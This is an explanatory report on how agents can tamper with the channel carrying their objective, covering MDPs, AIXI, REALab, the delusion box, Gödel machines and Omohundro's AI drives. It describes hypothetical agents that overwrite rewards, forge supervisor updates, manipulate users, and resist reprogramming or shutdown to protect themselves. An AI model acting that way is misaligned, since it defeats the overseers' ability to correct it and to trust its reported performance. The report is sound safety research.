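# How an agent inside its environment can tamper with the channel that carries its objective

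## What standard agent models assume about the goal signal

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, designers express the objective as a numerical reward, and the agent learns to act so as to maximize the total reward it receives. The reward usually comes from a chain of sensors, programs and people, and an agent that acts in the same world as this chain may be able to interfere with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "tampering" for cases where an agent interferes with whatever represents or communicates its intended objective and then pursues the corrupted objective instead.

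The standard mathematical models of agents mostly leave this problem out, and their notation shows why.

### The loop and the Markov decision process

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the usual picture. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives the state $S_t$ of its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, and selects an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$. Repeating this gives a history:

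$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \dots$$

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a rule for what follows what. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards and a function

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}.$$

If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then $p$ gives the probability that state $s'$ and reward $r$ come next. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions affect what comes next only through the present state. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards up to some last step $T$. Many authors split $p$ into a transition function, which gives the next state, and a reward function, which gives the reward.

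Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small MDP as their running example. The agent walks around a grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from the next cell. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area}.$$

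The state is the position of everything on the grid, an action is a step, and the rules for pushing define the transition function. A diamond earns a reward of 1 for each step it is in the goal area. If it arrives at step 5 of a 20-step episode and stays, it earns 16 in total. A rock in the goal area cancels out the reward from one diamond. An agent that maximises the total reward therefore brings diamonds in early and keeps rocks out, which is what the designers wanted.

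The formula takes the positions straight off the grid. Nothing in this world counts the diamonds, and nothing carries the count to the agent.

### AIXI

The MDP above says nothing about how an agent should cope when it has no idea what world it is in. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter first proposed in 2000, is an idealised answer: an agent that assumes only that some computer program generates its environment. It works from its whole past of actions $a$, observations $o$ and rewards $r$ rather than from a known state. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in cycle $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ cycles as

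$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment. A universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum runs over every program that reproduces what the agent has already seen and then produces the future being considered. Each such program gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then average over what the environment might send and select the best available action at every later step, working back to the action the agent has to take now.

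No computer can run AIXI exactly, since a program can only approach its choices in the limit. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built a computable approximation and treated AIXI itself as a standard of optimal behaviour when computation is unlimited.

The rule doesn't mention the task, so diamonds can affect AIXI's choices only through $r$. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) explicitly makes the same choice: the reward is part of the perception that the environment generates, so the environment defines the goal. AIXI therefore ranks futures by the rewards it will receive, regardless of how they are produced. Some of the programs it considers may describe worlds in which threatening the person who hands out rewards brings more of them.

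Hutter considered this problem by imagining a robot with AIXI for a brain and a human teacher. He asked whether the robot would manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward, and whether it would hack its own reward system. He guessed that it probably would not hack the system, because an early death would leave it little reward in the long run. But he also cited a paper by Ring and Orseau, whose delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent set its own observations, counts against his guess. Whatever the robot would do, the rule includes no separate quantity, such as the reward the teacher meant to give, that would make a hacked future count as a failure.

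### Agents outside and inside their world

Both models take the following for granted:

1. The channels are fixed. The agent affects the world only through its actions, and the world affects the agent only through what it observes and the rewards it gets.
2. The agent stands outside. Nothing that happens in the environment can change how it chooses.
3. The reward arrives unaltered. Whatever number the agent receives is the correct score for the task.

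Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because its policy (its rule for turning histories into actions) is fixed and no event in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses, so none of them contains an agent like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if an AIXI agent's environment includes another AIXI agent, the true environment is not among the first agent's hypotheses.

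Everitt and colleagues examine the implicit assumptions of MDPs and find most of them tolerable. Dividing time into fine enough steps loses little. The state can include the whole universe, and the laws of physics presumably stay the same from one step to the next. However, Everitt and colleagues question whether designers can assign rewards so that maximizing reward amounts to completing the task.

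Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), explain the gap between the models and real agents with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller, and he is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy is "playing real life", and lives inside the thing she is trying to change. Four features set her apart:

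- She has no well-defined input and output channels. Her decision is one more fact about the world, and the world may even contain copies of her.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, which means she has to worry about changing her own goals by mistake.
- Her parts are similar to the parts of everything around her.

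Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic, and agents like Emmy embedded. They warn that the four features are entangled, and the research that grew around them covers far more than goals. Two features matter most for the goal signal. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is made of the same material as her environment. Whatever carries her objective to her is another object in her world, and she may be able to tamper with it.

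An agent doesn't need all four features to have this problem. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, agents cannot change their own source code or internal activations, but they can push the objects that store their reward.

### The reward process

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the reward as computed in the environment, while granting that in animals and robots this presumably happens inside the body. It counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent, and says the agent must not be able to change the reward arbitrarily because the reward defines the task. This is a requirement on whoever sets up the problem. It is easy to meet in a simulator, but in a building full of equipment somebody has to enforce it. Placing the reward in the environment does not put it out of the agent's reach, because the environment is what the agent acts on.

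Suppose someone builds the rocks and diamonds environment on a warehouse floor, with a robot as the agent. The reward process is then everything that turns the state of the floor into the number the robot receives, and the robot could interfere at every step.

The robot could hold a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera above the goal area. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, which makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Both are examples of input tampering, in which the reward function works as written but scores false information about the world.

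The reward function is a program that counts the diamonds and rocks in the picture and subtracts the rocks from the diamonds. The robot could edit this program so that rocks count in its favour. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use the bug to set the score directly.

The resulting number travels to the robot's learning algorithm, and the robot could overwrite it on the way. Kumar and colleagues see no real difference between overwriting the number and editing the program, as long as the agent observes the same numbers.

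Finally, a supervisor watches the floor and corrects the program when it rewards the wrong thing. The robot could avoid her or forge a correction. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that always gives the maximum reward. An agent can also influence people more subtly. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It gets the user hooked on addictive games because the user's wishes then become easier to predict and satisfy, which raises the ratings without breaking any hardware.

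Interference with the program, its output or the corrections that update it counts as reward-function tampering. In each case, the observed reward, which is the number the agent gets, differs from the intended reward, which would correctly score the task the designers had in mind.

### Secure feedback, and the two jobs of reward

Kumar and colleagues give the name secure feedback assumption to the premise that rules all this out: the agent's actions cannot corrupt the feedback it receives. To drop the premise, they add a corruption function $c$ to the MDP. If $D_{t+1}$ is the feedback that the provider sends, then (leaving out a term for questions the agent may ask) the agent receives

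$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, D_{t+1}).$$

Secure feedback is the special case in which $c$ always returns $D_{t+1}$ unchanged. In the general case, the agent can affect the signal through $S_{t+1}$, because its action helps determine the next state, which helps determine what happens to the signal. The formula covers only damage that occurs after the provider has sent the signal. It assumes that the provider saw the true state, so it would need to be extended to cover the photograph in front of the camera, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

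They also point out that "reward" has two meanings. As evaluation, it measures how well the agent performs the intended task. As feedback, it is what the agent learns from. The people who pose the task choose the evaluation, while the people who build the agent choose the feedback and may prefer demonstrations or advice about which actions are good to a copy of the evaluation. The agent cannot influence the evaluation, which never has to reach it and may be impractical to compute outside a simulation. Feedback has to reach the agent, so it passes through the world. In the warehouse, the evaluation depends on what is actually in the goal area, and the feedback is the number the agent receives over the wire. An ordinary MDP uses the same symbol for both, so it cannot describe an agent that receives high reward but performs the task badly.

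The secure feedback assumption is often reasonable. Simulators keep the reward channel separate from the simulated world, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically away from the machines that compute its rewards. Learning from previously collected data also leaves little opportunity to tamper. The assumption is much harder to defend when the feedback comes from a person and the task requires talking to that person, because the actions that accomplish the task also influence the person giving the feedback.

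### Tampering is different from gaming

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without interfering with the reward process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might find a way to capture them even if that means losing the game. This behaviour is reward gaming, because the captures are counted correctly but the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

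Kumar and colleagues' example of tampering is an AI system that manages an economy and gets its reward from indicators such as unemployment and GDP. It might find ways to influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not change. The system would also be prone to gaming, since even a long list of indicators leaves out things people care about, and the AI would probably sacrifice those. The two faults need different repairs, because a perfect list of indicators would end the gaming but the AI could still manipulate the surveys.

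Gaming and tampering are hard to distinguish when an agent interferes with its sensors. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of reward tampering, but they also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the reward function receives misleading inputs but is not itself altered. In this report, "gaming" refers only to cases where the whole reward process, including the sensors, works as built.

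Intent does not help identify tampering either. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to maintain its feedback mechanism, so they propose measuring how much corruption occurs and how well the agent does its task, both against a baseline agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that it is impossible to determine from a standard MDP alone whether tampering has occurred, because someone first has to designate part of the environment as the reward function. The plain rocks-and-diamonds grid has no such part, so they add tiles that set the value of rocks and diamonds.

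## Agents that can rewrite their own inputs and code, 1954 to 2012

### Rats, Eurisko and AIXI

The best-known early case of an agent with direct access to its own reward is an experiment at McGill University in which rats stimulated their own brains (Olds and Milner, 1954). According to the review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), James Olds had noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had received a pulse of current through an electrode in its brain. The experimenters soon built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the pulse itself. X-rays suggested that the electrode's tip lay in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain.

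Pressing a lever or pedal gave the rat one brief pulse of current and nothing else. In boxes of the kind Olds used, rats stepped on a pedal that delivered no current about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they stood to look out of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, they pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the original rates as comparable to those that natural rewards produce. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some of Olds's later rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest.

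*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the term "wireheading" to these rats, which neglected eating to activate the wire. The experimenters had installed the wire, so the rats' behavior shows only that an animal will use such a shortcut once it is there.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding new ideas, and scored each one by the value of what it helped to discover. In the early 1980s, one heuristic got a high score by adding itself to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something good. It could do this because Eurisko let heuristics write to the record of credit.

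Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar argument about AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser. According to the LessWrong wiki, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it.

### One template for four agents

Yudkowsky's argument concerned agents that maximise reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked whether agents with other objectives would do the same. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, start from AIXI and change what it maximises. The environment is still an unknown program, and the agent still assigns each possible program a prior probability. But a utility function $u$ replaces the sum of rewards. It gives a number to any history $h$ of actions and observations, and a horizon function $w$ sets how much each future step counts. The agent chooses its action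 by three rules:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

These rules carry out AIXI's alternating averages and maxima for any choice of $u$. The middle rule weights each observation $o$ by its probability $\rho$ given the history and the action, and the bottom rule adds a history's own utility to the value of the best action available next. ($|h|$ is the length of the history.)

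If $u$ is the latest reward and each program has a prior weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, the result is AIXI. Ring and Orseau compare four choices of $u$ and $w$:

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half the one before |
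| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, so the less probable the history, the better | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

None of these utility functions refers to the state of the world. The goal-seeking agent might have the goal "a diamond in the goal area", but it can only use its observations to check whether the diamond is there.

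### The delusion box

The delusion box is a device that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau call the rest of the world the inner environment. The agent's action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action on the inner environment, which replies with an observation $o^e_t$. The part $d_t$ is a computer program of the agent's own choosing. The box runs this program on the observation, and the agent receives the output:

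$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start, the box runs a program that passes every observation through unchanged. The agent has to discover by exploring that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot access the program, to stress how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

A robot in the warehouse with the diamonds and rocks builds a crude delusion box if it holds a photograph in front of the camera or overwrites the reward number sent to the learning algorithm. The formal delusion box covers both cases because the reward is part of the observation.

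The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Only doubt about whether the box works could keep it from doing this.

Suppose that the box pays 1 per step if it works, that a failed attempt yields 0.5, and that honest work averages 0.7. If $p$ is the probability the agent gives to success, it prefers the box when

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0.5 > 0.7, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.4.$$

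So the agent uses the box even when it thinks the attempt will probably fail.

Ring and Orseau's own bound is more cautious. Let $P$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward for leaving it alone. They count a failed attempt as worth nothing, so using the box is worth at least $P$. They also allow that honest work might earn the full 1 per step in a world without a box, so honesty is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent must therefore switch to the box by the time

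$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.7$ this comes to about 0.77. The agent may well switch earlier, since both assumptions favour honest work.

The figure of 0.4 applies to an agent that has to choose one course and stick to it. An agent that can try the box once and go back to work if it fails needs far less confidence. Over 100 steps, a failed try reduces its reward by 0.2 once, while success adds 0.3 on every step, or 30 in all. It should try the box if it thinks the chance of success is better than about 0.7 per cent. Making tampering unlikely to succeed is therefore a weak deterrent when the agent loses little by failing. If a single failure ended all reward for the remaining steps, the threshold would rise to 70 per cent.

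**The goal-seeking agent uses the box too.** It can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it, so it prefers the quickest route. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes $k$ steps, and reaching the goal honestly takes $l$ steps. Using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-k}$ and honest work is worth $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box if $P > 2^{k-l}$. If the box takes three steps and honest work takes eight, any probability above 1/32 is enough. The agent stops preferring the box only when honest work is about as fast.

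This agent has a goal test instead of a reward signal. It commits input tampering by feeding false observations to the test, which still works as written. The reinforcement-learning agent replaces the reward itself, which is reward-function tampering.

**The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box to make its observations predictable.** A good predictor makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it has learned environment $q$, because each mistake rules out at least half of the environments it still considers possible. With AIXI's prior, it could make about 1,000 mistakes while learning an environment that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe. The agent can discover that it has a delusion box long before then, because the environments that contain a box have more total prior probability than the true environment alone, and so it needs fewer mistakes to become convinced that a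 box exists. Once it considers a box more likely than not, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence, such as endless zeros, and never makes another mistake.

**The knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids using the box.** It tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its prior, which means ruling out as many candidate environments as it can. It learns nothing new about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. At best, using the box confirms that its world contains one. Observing the inner environment lets it narrow the candidates further, towards the true one. Ring and Orseau make this argument only for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also say only that the agent won't use the box "consistently", so it may still experiment with it.

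According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), this exception requires that the agent cannot program the box to produce all observations at random with equal probability and cannot already predict the environment. If the box could produce true random noise, every string of noise would be very improbable, and the agent could satisfy its utility function without observing the world.

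Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. This is an advantage only if the designers want knowledge. In the warehouse, the agent would study the floor and move diamonds only when doing so taught it something. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is too specialised to help people who want agents for other purposes, and that the agent is still prone to unintended instrumental actions, meaning harmful steps that happen to serve its goal.

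Of the three agents that use the box, only the reinforcement-learning agent can keep observing the world. It can replace only its reward, so it still sees and reasons as well as before. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user whose mind stays clear. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world. This difference becomes important once the world can harm the agents.

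### The simpleton gambit

The agents so far are immortal, in that their code keeps running whatever they do with the box. In a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent modify its own code and let the environment read that code but not alter it. They use a thought experiment called the simpleton gambit to ask whether an agent would change itself to its own detriment.

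In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can get an extremely high reward, higher than any other it could obtain, by changing itself so that it can only take some default action from then on. An environment that can read the agent's code can check that it has made the change. A utility maximiser accepts the offer. If it expects 70 from 100 steps of honest work and 100 from 100 steps as a simpleton, becoming a simpleton is the better plan by its own standard, and it places no separate value on remaining intelligent.

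The agent could also be wrong about the offer. If the promised reward never comes, the simpleton can no longer change its behaviour or its code, whereas the other agents can stop using a disappointing box. Ring and Orseau call an agent mortal when its code can change so that it no longer optimises its utility function.

### Reward seekers that only try to survive

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write to the agent's code. The code is now stored in the inner environment, although an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs it. At each step, the agent outputs a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its own next code. The environment then determines the next code, and may keep the proposal, damage it or replace it.

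For comparison, they define a survival agent. Its utility is 1 at every step when its code is still the original code and 0 otherwise, so it cares about nothing except staying as it is. They then argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves in exactly the same way. They work with a simple case:

- The agent's code can be in only two states: the original reward-seeking program, or a simpleton that always takes the same action and always sets the box to output 0.
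- The agent can change its reward with the box and still receive the true information from the inner environment through the rest of its observation.
- The agent is the optimal version, which already knows the true environment.

If the original code is intact, the optimal agent sets the box to output the maximum reward of 1. If the environment has replaced the code with the simpleton, the simpleton sets the box to output 0. The reward is therefore 1 if the original code has survived and 0 otherwise, which is also the survival agent's utility function. Since the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent also have the same horizon, the same behaviour is optimal for both.

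The warehouse robot would set its reward to 1 and then work only to protect its program and the device that keeps the reward at 1. It would still watch the floor closely for threats. It would tend to the diamonds only if neglecting them might lead someone to reprogram it.

Hutter guessed that the risk of an early death would keep a robot running AIXI from hacking its reward system. In Ring and Orseau's setting, the agent tampers anyway, then avoids death so that it can keep tampering. Hutter's reasoning would hold if tampering itself made death much more likely, for instance because the supervisor checks the wiring and shuts down any robot that has touched it.

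The result depends heavily on the simpleton getting a reward of 0. If the replacement program also set the box to 1 and kept it there, the original agent would have no reason to resist being overwritten. If the replacement got more reward than the original could, the agent would welcome it, as in the simpleton gambit. A reward seeker protects its code only as long as it expects a change to reduce its reward, whereas the survival agent protects its code regardless of reward. Ring and Orseau say that the special case has a more general meaning and holds "under reasonable circumstances", and damage to a real agent would often cut off its reward. But the equivalence comes from how they set up the damage, and it need not hold for every change to an agent's code.

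Blindness is a bigger problem for the other two agents that would use the box. The goal-seeking agent needs information from the world to stay safe, but faking its goal means replacing that information. Ring and Orseau consider two results likely. The agent might first find a safe state in which it can use the box for long enough, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Or it might pursue its real goal in the inner environment, unless the danger there drives it back to the box. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma" because learning about threats helps it live longer but requires making prediction errors, which it is trying to avoid.

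The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, since a simpleton learns nothing, but survival isn't enough for it. Ring and Orseau show this with a similar agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent must be intact to be surprised, but being intact doesn't guarantee surprises. Its utility function therefore differs from the survival agent's, and it has to keep investigating the world.

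The goal of survival can also make an agent timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it will never find out if the danger later disappears.

### What the arguments leave unproved

Hibbard objects that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau would not dispute this, since they give proofs where they can and otherwise present "statements" and "arguments" in place of theorems and proofs.

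The arguments show what an agent does once it believes in the box, but their largest gap is that they don't establish that every agent will come to believe in it. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument needs, and they cite earlier work by Orseau for this style of proof. Hibbard says that the agent can raise the probability as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, but it may not explore that much. Ring and Orseau use the same style of proof to show that a survival agent can stop exploring for good, and they credit the technique to work on AIXI. A reward-seeking agent that settles early into earning high rewards without tampering might likewise never discover the box.

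The survival result and the result about knowledge-seeking agents both concern an agent that knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, but they do not prove it.

Hibbard still accepts their conclusions and builds on them. He points out that the arguments work for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so the problem isn't specific to AIXI's prior. But they depend on utility functions computed only from observations, and his remedy is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

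### Agents that their world computes

The mortal agents still have one part outside the world, the infinitely fast computer that runs their code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove that computer and ask how to measure the intelligence of an agent without it.

Orseau and Ring combine two older ideas. Shane Legg had proposed scoring an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the top score, but the measure ignores how much computation an agent needs, and an actual AIXI would compute forever without taking a single action. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" looks for the best program that a particular machine can run, given its speed and memory. The resulting agent can rewrite itself within fixed limits on time and memory, but nothing outside it can change its code yet.

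**Shared memory.** The next step, which they call space embedding, puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. At step $t$ the agent's code is $\pi_t$. It proposes a new version of itself, $\pi'$, and the environment returns the version that will actually run, $\pi_{t+1}$. If $h$ is the history up to and including $\pi_t$, and $h'$ is the same history with $\pi'$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ added, the value of the situation is

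$$V(h) := \sum_{\pi'} \pi_t(\pi') \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\pi')\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h') + V(h')\big].$$

Here $\pi_t(\pi')$ is the probability that the current code proposes $\pi'$, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment responds with $\pi_{t+1}$. The utility function $u$ scores the history, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much step $t$ counts.

The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations because the environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory and read the agent's actions from it. Such an agent can predict that people will install new sensors or better code in it, which AIXI can't do even in principle.

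Sharing memory also gives up some guarantees. For every reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that recognises its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1. So no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. In a separate paper on memory, Orseau and Ring find that it is hard to get guarantees about whether an agent can trust its memories, even with infinite computing power. They also show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

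**Shared computation.** In the formula above, an outside machine still works out $\pi_t(\pi')$ instantly, however long the calculation would really take. Space-time embedding hands this job to the environment as well. The agent's "thinking" is now one more process in the world, at whatever speed the world allows. Orseau and Ring fold the factor $\pi_t(\pi')$ into $\rho$ and arrive at

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

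The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains all programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence of states from step 1 to step $t$. A program's intelligence is the total utility that follows when it is placed in the world, averaged over the possible outcomes. The most intelligent program, $\pi^*$, is the one with the highest expected total. The length limit applies only at the start, because the environment then determines how large the agent becomes.

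AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every step because the agent chooses again each time, whereas this formula takes only one, over the initial program, and everything after that follows from $\rho$. Orseau and Ring accept that only the programmers who write $\pi_1$ therefore exercise genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. Their definition compares programs from the outside, so it doesn't need a theory of self-reference, even though an agent's calculation of the effects of its actions also affects the world. The best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works.

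They illustrate the measure with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 for as long as a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. With enough cells, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge the gliders. In doing so, it may drift from its original position, and its boundary may blur or disappear.

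In this framework, the utility function $u$ is part of the definition of the measure. Orseau and Ring note that the agent need not represent it in any way. The square of cells, for example, doesn't have to contain a description of the heart or a wish to protect it. Whoever compares the programs supplies $u$ and can choose how much of the world it covers. After the first step, $\pi_t$ can stand for the whole environment, so $u$ could equally count every live cell on the grid.

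This changes what counts as success for an agent that tampers. A warehouse robot that sets its own reward to 1 gains nothing and scores low if $u$ counts the diamonds actually in the goal area, but it gets the highest possible score if $u$ measures the number in its reward register. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, $u$ is an evaluation and not feedback, so the agent has no signal to intercept. But the designers still have to find a program that scores well on $u$, and if that program learns from a reward signal, the signal will again be part of the world.

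The equation is of little help in the search. Orseau and Ring concede that it makes an agent's individual actions harder to reason about than Russell's framework does, because it includes the exchange between agent and environment in $\rho$ instead of representing it separately. They also say that people know far too little about $\rho$, which represents our universe. Other researchers later worked on versions of AIXI that are part of their environment, including some published in 2025.

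## Judging future plans by the present goal, 2003 to 2016

A warehouse robot that sets its own reward to 1 is ranking plans by the reward it would receive if it carried them out. Its designers could instead give it a description of its goal and have it score every future it imagines against that description, including futures in which it no longer has the goal. A future with a perfect reward signal and an empty goal area would then score zero, because the robot does the scoring before it has tampered with anything. Researchers worked out several versions of this second rule between 2003 and 2016.

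### A machine that has to prove its rewrites are useful

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides when to rewrite. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

The program starts with two parts. One interacts with the environment, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. It has axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own initial code and a utility function $u$, and it generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. The program carries out a rewrite only after proving a statement of this form:

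$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's whole internal state and $Env$ is the state of the environment. The sign $\oplus$ means that the switchbit takes the value shown and the rest of the state is unchanged. If the switchbit is 1 at time $t_1$, control passes to the rewrite; if it is 0, the program keeps searching.

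The machine's present $u$ appears on both sides of the inequality. Suppose that $u$ counts diamonds in the goal area, and that a candidate rewrite would replace it with a function that always returns the maximum. The rewritten machine would always give itself the maximum score, but the inequality doesn't include that score. By the present $u$, the rewrite is worse because it leads to fewer diamonds, so the machine cannot prove that it is an improvement, as long as the machine's axioms are true. Hibbard quotes a later paper in which Schmidhuber draws the same conclusion.

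The rule also stops the machine from adopting the first improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite is worth 60, but further searching would probably turn up one worth 70, even after accounting for the extra search. Leaving the switchbit at 0 is then worth about 70, so the machine can't prove that switching now is better. Schmidhuber calls the rewrites that pass "globally optimal" because starting them now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might produce later.

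The proof requirement rules out many good rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore some improvements. A realistic machine also misses those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber offers a looser version that replaces $>$ with $\geq$, which lets the machine make a change once it has proved that the change does no harm.

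How much protection this gives depends on what $u$ measures. The typical choice in *Gödel Machines* is

$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,Env\Big],$$

the expected sum of the reward inputs $r$ over the rest of the machine's life. (The symbol $\mu$ stands for the probabilities that govern the environment.) A machine with this $u$ has the same weakness as AIXI: if it found a way to feed itself high rewards, it might well prove that a rewrite devoted to doing so was useful.

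### Why an agent would guard its goal

Schmidhuber built his rule into one particular machine. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would come to behave similarly. It would protect its utility function from modification and the systems that measure its utility from corruption.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk based on the paper, explains that when a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterward. The system therefore has good reason to look for faster algorithms, which improve all its later actions. Changing its utility function would direct those actions toward a different goal. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent would spend its future working against what it now values, so an agent that can foresee this will refuse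 the change.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is a physical object in the world:

- An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored copy. If the agent values the total time for which the function stored inside it equals zero, it should change the function.
- If the function takes up a lot of storage, the agent may delete parts that it never expects to use.
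- An agent might add a taste for retribution to its utility function and show the result to its rivals. The threat is then credible and may deter them from harming it. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

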